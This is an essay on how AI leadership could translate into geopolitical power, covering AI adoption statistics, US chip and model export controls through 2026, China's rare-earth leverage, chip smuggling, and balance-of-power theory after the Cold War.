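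By Microsoft's count, the United States ranked twenty-fourth in the share of its people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, which the Council on Foreign Relations credits to their investment in fast internet and digital training. The Council expects some countries to gain a great deal from AI without building a leading model, which fits Jeffrey Ding's view that adoption matters more than invention.

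The count of AI users includes anyone who uses a chatbot at all, so it is a poor guide to how much firms use AI in production. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7 percent used AI significantly and 27 percent did not use it yet. About 10 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods and services in September 2025, up from less than 4 percent two years earlier. Poor countries may stay behind for longer, because a robot that costs $30,000 a year to run can save money in Ohio but lose money in Malawi, where wages are lower.

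American companies still earn much of the money when foreigners use AI. In August 2025, American models received 93 percent of visits to the websites of the main American and Chinese language models. But China's share had jumped to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, then fell back to around 6 percent. Customers can evidently switch quickly when a cheaper product appears, and free Chinese models limit what American companies can charge.

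The evidence so far suggests that the United States has a large lead in building AI and a much smaller lead in benefiting from it. This evidence is a poor guide to what would happen if AI could do most jobs, because electricity, machines and land, which people now take for granted, would then become the scarce resources.

### Claiming the solar system

The leading country could also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest of these resources is solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's light reaches the Earth. A country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all others combined, if it could find enough raw material to build the collectors.

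Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the sun's output. If machines in space could build copies of themselves once a year, this would take about 44 years, or less than four years if they could do so every month. No such machines exist, and engineers would first have to learn to mine and manufacture in space with almost no people there.

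It is unclear whether the leader would get more than its proportional share of the energy collected in space. If the United States had 60 percent of world output, it might build 60 percent of the rockets and collectors and get 60 percent of the energy. But if each country's collectors doubled every month, a country that started a year early would have 4,096 times as many as its rival and could fill the best locations first. Other countries would have strong reasons to stop it, and rocket launches are hard to hide. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies, but there is no police force to enforce the rule.

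Even if countries divided the solar system's energy in proportion to their economic output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose the leader reaches 90 percent of world output because it has better technology. Eventually it would run out of important things to invent, the others would catch up, and its share would fall. But if it had already taken 90 percent of the solar system's energy, catching up in technology would not help the others, because there would be no energy left to claim. Of all the economic routes to control, this is the clearest case of lasting domination, and also the most speculative.

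### From output to power over others

A much larger economy would be a huge advantage in a long arms race. If the leader had 90 percent of world output and spent 3 percent of it on its military, all other countries together would have to spend 27 percent of theirs to match it. Countries rarely spend that much except in a major war. The leader could also give its friends cheap energy and medicine, or buy up companies and land abroad.

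Yet a country's share of world output has been a poor guide to its power over others. Britain never produced much more than 9 percent of that output from its own territory, but it ruled about a quarter of the world's land. The United States had a far larger share in 1945 but could not get Stalin to leave Poland. What a government can do with its wealth depends on its armed forces, its aims and others' ability to hurt it.

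In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects the great powers to remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons after AGI. Before 1945, a much richer country could usually hope to overwhelm a poorer one in a long war, but a poor country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons does not have to match its enemy's production. On this view, even a hundredfold increase in American output would not by itself let the United States dictate to Russia.

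A country whose economy had outgrown the rest of the world's could pay for more sensors, interceptors and shelters than any government can now afford, but it would still face all the other difficulties of disarming a nuclear rival.

Davidson sets aside the question of whether other states would use force to stop one country from outgrowing them. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, gives a reason they might. He applies Fearon's older theory that rational states can fight when one of them cannot credibly promise how it will behave once it becomes stronger. A country on its way to 90 percent of world output might sincerely promise to leave its neighbours alone, but they would have no way to hold a different government to that promise twenty years later.

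## Control of chips, cloud services and models as a means of pressure

A country that leads in AI can put pressure on others without overtaking them economically or militarily if they depend on chips, cloud services or models that it can withhold. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its strongest models. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to the most advanced one, Claude Mythos.

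Political scientists call it "weaponized interdependence" when a country uses its control over hubs in a global network to spy on other countries or cut them off from it. The theory is older than today's AI, and its best-known case involves banks.

### Why networks grow hubs

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) begins with why trade and communication become centralised. Connecting every pair of 11,000 banks directly would take about 60 million links, while a central messaging service needs only one link per bank. Once most banks have joined, a competing service has to persuade many of them to switch at the same time. Businesses build such hubs to save money, and governments later find them useful.

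A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. The government can also deny others access to the hub, which is called the "chokepoint effect". This goes further than refusing to trade with a country, because it can stop that country from trading with anyone else who uses the hub.

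This kind of pressure works only under fairly strict conditions. The network must have few hubs, which rules out oil, since a buyer can usually find another seller. The state, or allies that agree with it, must have jurisdiction over the hubs. The state also needs laws and agencies that can give the hubs orders. After 2001, for example, the United States could collect enormous amounts of foreign internet traffic from American companies, but it had no comparable power to make them cut other countries off. Finally, the target must depend on the network, so the pressure has little effect on a country that trades little.

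Britain met most of these conditions before the First World War, when it dominated the world's telegraph cables, shipping insurance and trade finance. The historian Nicholas Lambert found that British officials planned to use this position to wreck Germany's economy. By his account, they started in August 1914 but soon abandoned the most drastic measures, which were also hurting British business and angering the United States. In 虎嗅网's translation, the essay by Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt compares the AI supply chain to Britain's old network and describes chips, minerals and models as parts that the centre can switch on and off.

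### SWIFT and Iran

SWIFT is a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by one New York bank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace money going to terrorist groups, as Lawfare recounts. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks, on the European Union's orders and under heavy American pressure. Iran then had great trouble getting paid for its oil, and its exports of oil roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, though Europe had also stopped buying. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

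President Trump left that agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. European governments objected, but SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again within months. This time Iran made no new concessions, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far beyond the agreed limit. The economic damage was severe both times, but the second time the United States demanded much more and had just abandoned a deal. Cutting off a government's access gives it a reason to comply only if it believes that complying will restore that access.

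### The AI supply chain

AI has more hubs than banking, and the United States does not own all of them. The times in this table are rough.

| Layer | Who controls it | How to cut access | How soon it hurts | What can replace it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML in the Netherlands, plus Japanese and American firms | Refuse export licences, parts and repairs | Months for parts, years for new machines | Older machines |
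| Fabrication | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan | Forbid factories to fill the target's orders | About a year, as stocks run out | China's SMIC, at lower volume and higher cost |
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American firms | Refuse licences for chips or design software | One to three years, because old chips keep working | Huawei's chips, smuggled or rented chips |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Close accounts | Hours | Another provider or domestic data centres |
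| Frontier models and updates | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Block users by country | Immediately | Open-weight models a few months behind |

The technologies whose loss is felt soonest are mostly the easiest to replace. A government that loses access to an AI model notices immediately, but it can download a slightly worse one the same day. A country that cannot buy ASML's best chipmaking machines may notice little for years, and then find that it has no substitute.

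ASML has never sold its most advanced type of machine to China, because the Dutch government, at American urging, has withheld an export licence since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of their own. The Chinese government hoped to make working chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

The United States can restrict factories in other countries through the foreign direct product rule, which claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such technology. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Huawei drew on its stockpile of chips for a while, but its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold one of its phone brands. In September 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor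 made by SMIC. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, this was well beyond the 14/16-nanometre level at which American controls were meant to stop China. The cut-off had delayed Huawei by about three years, and SMIC was still roughly five years behind TSMC, which had mass-produced 7-nanometre chips since 2018.

A cloud cut-off works much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Employees lost access to their email. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares relying on foreign AI to flying from another country's airfields, and proposes measuring a country's AI sovereignty partly by the share of its computing power it controls. A country that rents four fifths of its AI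 computing from foreigners would score 0.2 on that measure.

Control of cloud services and models also lends itself to the panopticon effect, in which a country gathers information from the networks it controls. A trade ministry that drafts its negotiating position with an American chatbot sends that position to an American company, and US law lets the government demand records about foreigners from such companies. Farrell and Newman quote Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, as saying "This is a home game for us" about the similar US advantage in internet traffic.

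### American controls from 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* calls the policy a landmark in US-China relations.

The first version of the US chip export controls left a large gap because it covered only chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which had slower connections but much the same computing power. CSIS thinks officials overrated connection speed and underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips. Washington banned sales of the H800 to China a year later, but the Chinese company DeepSeek already had enough of them to train its V3 model, which used 2,048 H800s and was released in December 2024.

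Chinese companies also got around the controls by renting access to chips from cloud providers. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on an American blacklist, used Nvidia's A100 chips this way. In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

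### The AI Diffusion Rule and the return to selling

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. Most other countries could by default each import about 50,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 through 2027, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes would get none. The capped countries included Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that they would bitterly resent the cap.

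The rule would also have restricted exports of model weights for the first time, but only for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer, so the rule would not have covered many of the models it was meant to restrict.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, but it reversed the decision in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell such chips to China if they paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) treats the deal as redefining export control policy, which Washington had until then justified on national security grounds.

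In December 2025 the administration agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, which has nearly seven times the raw computing power of the H20. The Commerce Department made this official on 13 January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). It considers each licence individually. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports a worry that Nvidia would use scarce manufacturing capacity to make chips for China instead of for American customers.

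Supporters of H200 chip sales to China wanted Chinese companies to stay dependent on American chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that China's government wants to end that dependence. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the sales help Chinese developers in the short term but do not appear to slow China's move to its own chips. On this evidence, the sales have so far given the United States little lasting leverage.

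### The remote access rule of November 2026

Renting American chips through the cloud was still the easiest way around the export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department clear authority over foreigners' remote use of these chips. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that many people saw a gap in the department's existing powers.

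The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap by regulating the chips instead of the cloud service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters.

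The threshold is 12 million in aggregate "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, with roughly a tenth of the computing power that trained GPT-4. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to divide a large contract among several sites.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above this level have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions." The rule's effect depends heavily on how strictly the department enforces it, because Chinese companies rent so much of their computing power abroad.

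The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt, although their suppliers have to report the sales. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence to get these chips for a data centre in Malaysia, while Microsoft does not. The rule will probably shift some business in those five countries to American cloud companies, which would strengthen Washington's control over cloud services as well as chips.

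### Cutting off Claude Mythos

The June 2026 order went further than any chip control because it applied to friendly governments and took away something they were about to use. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the order also covered Fable, a more limited, public version of Mythos. At about the same time, the government barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions.

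The cutoff showed that the United States could withdraw a frontier model from every foreign user within days. The US government does not seem to have demanded anything from the countries it cut off, so this was not coercion in the strict sense.

The harm to a country from losing access to American models would depend on the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". At present, the country could use Chinese open-weight models that are only months behind. Winter-Levy expects that in a "Chokepoint World", where progress is rapid and the gap is wide, the United States would have both the means and the motive to keep the best systems to itself.

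A smaller country may protect itself best by controlling something the United States needs, as the Netherlands and Japan do in chipmaking. Most countries have nothing comparable, and several are funding their own AI programmes instead.

### China's own chokepoints

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors, missiles and disk drives. Chinese leaders have used this position more often as American controls have grown. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes how China restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users after Washington tightened its chip rules in December 2024.

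In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. That month the US government stopped American companies from selling chip design software to China, then allowed the sales again in early July, after China agreed to release more rare earths.

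Both countries expanded their export controls that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a rule that closely copied the American foreign direct product rule. Three weeks later, both sides backed down. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, the United States suspended the subsidiary rule until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its October controls and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

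This is the best evidence so far about how the two countries' leverage compares. The United States had a much stronger position in chips, but it could not withstand a long shortage of magnets. It could build mines and refineries outside China, and China could develop a replacement for ASML's machines, but either would take years. Until one side ends its dependence, each can harm the other in response to a serious escalation.

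In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

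China's controls on AI models look much weaker than its controls on rare earths, because American companies sell better models. They might matter more to countries that have built public services on free Chinese models. China cannot recall the models those countries have already downloaded, but it could withhold new ones.

### Smuggling, lost sales and the search for alternatives

Two researchers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. Asia Times reports that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered the country illegally, mostly in complete racks, and sold for 50 percent more than in the United States. At that price, a Chinese company gets a third fewer chips than an American company with the same budget. This would be a fairly mild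 handicap if smugglers could supply as many chips as Chinese companies wanted.

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that American officials have been investigating it since 2024 over concerns that it sent chips to restricted destinations. The officials refer only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred." *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* (Tom's Hardware), about the company's former chief executive, puts the number of banned chips moved into China at 240,000, mostly H100s and H200s. If that is right, a single operation supplied about three times the computing power of the large Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia.

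Controls also reduce sales for companies in the country that imposes them. Nvidia's sales in China, including Hong Kong, were about $17 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, or 13 percent of its revenue. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huawei gained some of the sales Nvidia lost and can spend the money on developing better chips.

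Analysts disagree about how much the controls caused China's push to make its own chips. Farrell and Newman think that an American ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 led the Chinese government to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. CNAS (2025) counters that Xi Jinping backed efforts to replace Nvidia long before Washington restricted its sales. Both accounts can be true, because the government already wanted domestic chips, but Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's while they could get them. The controls gave Huawei customers that no state plan had been able to provide.

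Pressure can drive away allies as well as rivals. In 2019, Britain, France and Germany created a payment channel called INSTEX so that companies could trade with Iran without American banks. The Belfer Center cites it as an example of how states start building alternatives when another state overuses its control of a network hub. INSTEX completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023, because few companies would risk losing the American market. Threats to leave a network are therefore often hard to carry out. Leaving American AI would be easier, because open-weight models already exist and a company can switch without its bank's approval.

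### Whether the controls slowed China

The controls have held back China's chip industry, as Somala and Bye's low forecast for Huawei suggests. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that Chinese chips are falling further behind, largely because of American and allied controls. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

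The effect on Chinese models is much harder to see. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* reports Nvidia's view that the controls had only stifled American economic and technological leadership. Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but the small gap between American and Chinese models gives its argument some support.

In May 2025 China had about a fifth as much computing power in AI clusters as the United States. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability tenfold a year, a developer with a fifth of the leader's computing power would reach each level about eight months after the leader. With 1/25 of the computing power, the ratio of Huawei's forecast output to Nvidia's, the delay would be about 17 months. The measured gaps are mostly smaller than either figure, partly because Chinese companies also rent and smuggle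 chips and train on American models' answers.

The calculation suggests that the chip shortage could explain the whole gap, so Chinese models might be level with American ones without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. The controls' effect on the models remains a guess, though, because nobody can observe how the last four years would have gone without them.

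The effect of the shortage is clearer in how many people Chinese companies can serve. For several weeks in February 2025, DeepSeek did not let developers add credit to their accounts because its servers could not meet demand.

### Denying a rival and coercing it

Most American chip controls were meant to keep China weaker rather than to change its behaviour. The two aims conflict, because a country that has already cut off its rival has less left to threaten it with. The clearest success in changing a country's behaviour came in the United Arab Emirates, which wanted American chips and had no good substitute. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

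China is much harder to pressure. It has its own chips, considerable control over the supply of rare earths, and a government determined not to depend on American goodwill. In August 2025, less than a month after the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, Chinese officials were urging companies not to buy it.

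## Why other states did not balance against the United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, many scholars expected other countries to combine against the United States. They based this on balance-of-power theory, whose best-known modern version appeared in a 1979 book by Kenneth Waltz. According to the theory, no world government protects states from each other, so each must look after its own survival. A state much stronger than the rest could attack or bully them, and they can't be sure that it won't. They therefore try to offset its strength, or balance against it, by building up their own forces (internal balancing) or forming alliances (external balancing).

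European history seemed to support the idea that states join together against one that grows too powerful. Coalitions had stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler from dominating the continent. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Kenneth Waltz expected other states to balance American power too, and named Japan, China and Germany or a West European state as possible great powers. The same year, Christopher Layne predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* that unipolarity would give way to a world of several great powers between 2000 and 2010.

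### What other countries did

The American lead grew during the 1990s. *America Unrivaled* (Ikenberry 2002) reports that the American economy grew by 27 percent between 1990 and 1998, the European Union's by 15 percent and Japan's by 9 percent, while Russia's shrank by about 40 percent. According to *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro 2014), the United States accounted for almost half of the world's military spending over the preceding decade and about 80 percent of the world's spending on military research.

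The table uses World Bank figures for output and military spending estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), all at market exchange rates.

| Year | US share of world output | China's share of world output | US military spending compared with China's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 25% | 2% | 22 times |
| 2000 | 30% | 4% | 14 times |
| 2010 | 23% | 9% | 7 times |
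| 2024 | 26% | 17% | 3 times |

Other states mostly spent less on their militaries or moved closer to the United States. Germany cut its military spending from more than 2 percent of its output in 1990 to about 1.5 percent in 2000. Japan kept its spending near 1 percent and agreed in 1997 to give American forces more help in a regional crisis. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999. Russia and China signed a friendship treaty in 2001, but neither promised to defend the other.

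In 2000 Waltz still held that the theory predicts that balances will return, but not when. Earlier great wars had left several great powers, which could quickly form a new balance, whereas the Cold War left only one. This explains the delay reasonably well, but a prediction without a date is almost impossible to refute. Layne had given a date, and in 2006 he conceded that both men's predictions "were wrong", though he thought China's rise might still support the reasoning.

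### A lead too large to close

*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs. In Wohlforth's view, once the strongest state passes a certain threshold, other states are unwilling to bear the burden of offsetting its power. In 2000, by SIPRI's estimates, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, China and Russia together spent little more than half as much on their armed forces as the United States did. To match American spending, all six would have had to join a coalition and nearly double their budgets, and four of them were American allies.

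Organising such a coalition is also difficult. Suppose restraining the leader is worth $10 billion to each of ten states, and a strong enough coalition costs $60 billion in total. If they share the cost equally, each pays $6 billion and gains $10 billion. But each would do better if the other nine paid for the coalition without it. If the coalition works only when nearly everyone joins, the first member also takes a risk. It could pay its $6 billion, lose trade with the leader worth another $20 billion, and get nothing because the others stayed out.

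In their 2008 book *World Out of Balance*, Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued that balance-of-power theory should predict different responses to a state that is already dominant and one that is still rising. The coalitions against Napoleon and Hitler were trying to stop a state from becoming dominant. The United States was already dominant in 1991, so the difficulty of organising a coalition worked in its favour. Layne came to accept that balancing against an established hegemon is harder than against a rising one.

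The size of the gap explains well why Russia did not balance, since it could hardly pay its soldiers. It explains Japan less well. Japan's economy in 1995 was about 70 percent as large as the American one at that year's exchange rates, and Japan could have roughly quadrupled its military budget by spending the same share of its output as the United States. Layne points out that Waltz's other candidates also had troubles at home, and *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) describes how Russian decline and Japanese stagnation widened the gap. But Japan does not seem to have wanted to balance in the first place.

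### An ocean away

Stephen Walt argued in 1987 that states balance against threats, not power alone. How threatening a strong state is also depends on how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive it seems. John Mearsheimer put even more weight on geography. An army that has to cross an ocean to invade a great power is very unlikely to conquer it, so Germany and Japan had little reason to fear conquest by the United States.

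Because the United States was far away, other states also found it useful as a protector against their neighbours. A country that built up its forces to match the Americans would first alarm its neighbours, who would ask Washington for help. Waltz quotes a European diplomat as saying, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own."

In 2010, Jack Levy and William Thompson used five centuries of alliances to test whether geography affected when states formed coalitions. They found that European states often combined against the strongest land power on their continent, but much less often against the leading sea power, and that stronger sea powers faced fewer and smaller coalitions. The famous coalitions had formed against neighbours with large armies. If Levy and Thompson are right, scholars were wrong to expect the same response to a distant naval power, and the lack of a coalition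 against the United States in the 1990s was not much of an anomaly.

The United States could still attack countries across an ocean. Mearsheimer's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, in The National Interest, lists six American wars between 1991 and 2011, from Iraq to Libya. Layne rejects Mearsheimer's view that oceans stop a great power from dominating other regions, pointing out that the United States has kept forces in Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf for decades. Distance gave Germany more reason to feel safe than it gave Iraq or Serbia, but those two were far too weak to balance against the United States.

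### Rules and restraint

Ikenberry argues that institutions made American power more acceptable. Allies in NATO had a say in American plans and could usually predict what Washington would do. Members of the World Trade Organization could challenge American trade policy, and sometimes won. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, lost the case, and lifted them in December 2003 under threat of European retaliation. If rules bind a strong state in this way, weaker states have less reason to arm against it.

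Waltz argued that powerful states create institutions and drop them when they stop being useful. In 1971, for example, President Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold without asking America's partners, even though convertibility was a central part of the monetary system the United States had designed.

The Iraq war was a better test of whether institutional restraint kept other states from forming a coalition against the United States. The Bush administration had already rejected the Kyoto climate agreement and the International Criminal Court, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq without the UN Security Council's approval. If institutional restraint had been the main obstacle, a coalition should have started to form. France and Germany opposed the war loudly, but neither left NATO or began a large military build-up, and France rejoined NATO's military command in 2009. Institutions probably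 made cooperation easier, but other states did not stop cooperating when the United States ignored the rules.

### Safety without allies

In the past, a great power that failed to balance against a stronger state might lose its independence. Monteiro argues that nuclear weapons removed this danger because a state that can retaliate against any invader is safe without matching the strongest state's army. Russia in the 1990s is good evidence. Its army lost a war in Chechnya in 1996, yet no foreign government seriously considered invading. China was content with about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States.

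The Cold War is a problem for this explanation, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and still built huge alliances and tens of thousands of warheads. Monteiro can partly answer this, because in his theory restraint also depends on economic policy. A nuclear state doesn't fear conquest, but it may fear that the leading state will keep it poor, so that it falls behind until its weapons no longer protect it. American preponderance can therefore last as long as the United States accommodates the economic growth of other major powers.

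For a long time the United States accommodated China's economic growth. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 with American support, and its exports grew enormously. Since 2018 the United States has imposed high tariffs on Chinese goods and restricted sales of advanced chips, and in 2021 researchers studying satellite images found that China was building hundreds of new missile silos. The timing fits Monteiro's theory that a nuclear-armed power will balance against the dominant state if that state tries to hold back its economic growth, though one case can't establish it. Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons, so they depended on the American guarantee for the safety such weapons provide.

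### Whether diplomacy counts as balancing

Some scholars replied that states were balancing in less obvious ways. In 2005 Robert Pape and T. V. Paul published separate articles on "soft balancing", the use of diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to frustrate a dominant state without confronting it militarily. Their best examples came from the Iraq war. France, Germany and Russia kept the Security Council from authorising the invasion, and the Turkish parliament refused to let about 62,000 American troops open a northern front from Turkey.

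Layne describes two related strategies. In "economic prebalancing", a state catches up in wealth and technology before it risks an arms race, as he thought China was doing. In "leash-slipping", a state that does not fear an American attack still builds up its forces so that it can act independently. The European Union's plan for a rapid reaction force of 60,000 soldiers might be an example of leash-slipping, but the force never deployed at that size.

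Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected that soft balancing looks identical to ordinary diplomatic friction. States often argue with their friends, usually over matters unrelated to the distribution of power. Turkey and Germany had reason enough to refuse to support the Iraq war without worrying about American primacy. Most Turks opposed the war, and Turkish politicians feared that it would lead to a Kurdish state on their border. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had campaigned against the war in a close election.

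If these governments had been motivated by opposition to American power, they should also have obstructed American policies that did not harm them. But France and Germany had soldiers serving alongside the Americans in Afghanistan in 2003. The soft balancing over Iraq also achieved little, since American troops took Baghdad within three weeks of invading.

Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, is more willing to widen the definition of balancing, but finds that the evidence still contradicts balance-of-power theory when he does. He separates the claim that states try to balance from the claim that they succeed. If states tried to balance but generally failed, that would support the first claim but refute the second.

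### Older systems of states

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe. In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Kaufman, Little, Wohlforth and their contributors tested the theory on international systems that few political scientists had studied. They asked whether a balance survived in each system and, where it did not, whether states had tried to preserve one.

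| System | Leading state | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria | It conquered most of the region, then fell to the Babylonians and Medes |
| Greece, fifth century BCE | Persia | An alliance of Greek cities stopped the invasion |
| Mediterranean, from about 200 BCE | Rome | It ruled the whole region for centuries |
| India, 600–232 BCE | Magadha | It grew into an empire over most of the subcontinent |
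| China, to 221 BCE | Qin | It conquered all its rivals |
| The Americas, from 1400 | The Aztecs and Incas | Each dominated its region until the Spaniards came |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | Korea and Vietnam mostly accepted its primacy |

Kaufman and colleagues found that the outcome was hegemony rather than balance "over and over again". States often tried to balance. In 853 BCE about a dozen kings stopped an Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria, but their alliance soon broke up. A century later, the king of Judah asked Assyria for help against his neighbours Damascus and Israel. Assyria destroyed both and made Judah pay tribute.

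China's Warring States provide the clearest case of failed balancing. *Balancing in Ancient China* examines why the other states checked two earlier contenders, Wei and Qi, but failed against Qin. Traditional histories describe how Qin bribed ministers, made separate deals with distant states, and attacked its nearest neighbours first. Between 230 and 222 BCE, Qin conquered five of its six remaining rivals. The sixth, Qi, stayed out of the fighting and surrendered in 221 BCE with hardly a battle.

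Bribery and diplomacy only partly explain why balancing against Qin failed. Qin had reorganised its army and government in the fourth century BCE, and its rivals were slower to make similar reforms because powerful families stood to lose by them. Each province Qin conquered also gave it more grain and soldiers for the next campaign, so its rivals grew relatively weaker the longer they waited.

These cases refute the idea that balance is the normal condition of every system of states. They are less useful for estimating how often balancing fails, since great empires leave more records than small states that survived. They also suggest that Europe was lucky in its geography. When Spain, France or Germany threatened to dominate, powers from outside the centre, such as Russia and later the United States, could intervene. A worldwide system has no outside powers that could do this.

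### China and Russia catch up

China's military budget rose from 1/22 of America's in 1995 to about a third in 2024, mostly because China's economy grew. By SIPRI's estimates, the share of output that China spends on its armed forces has stayed at or below about 2 percent since the mid-1990s. Some people see the larger budget as the balancing that Waltz predicted, thirty years late, but a state trying hard to offset a rival usually increases that share. China's economic growth began with market reforms in 1978, when the world still had two superpowers, so it is hard to argue that unipolarity caused China's rise, as Layne's theory required.

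American power did influence which weapons China bought. After American carriers approached Taiwan in 1996, China invested heavily in submarines and missiles that could keep such ships away from its coast. This looks like internal balancing, paid for by economic growth that would have happened anyway.

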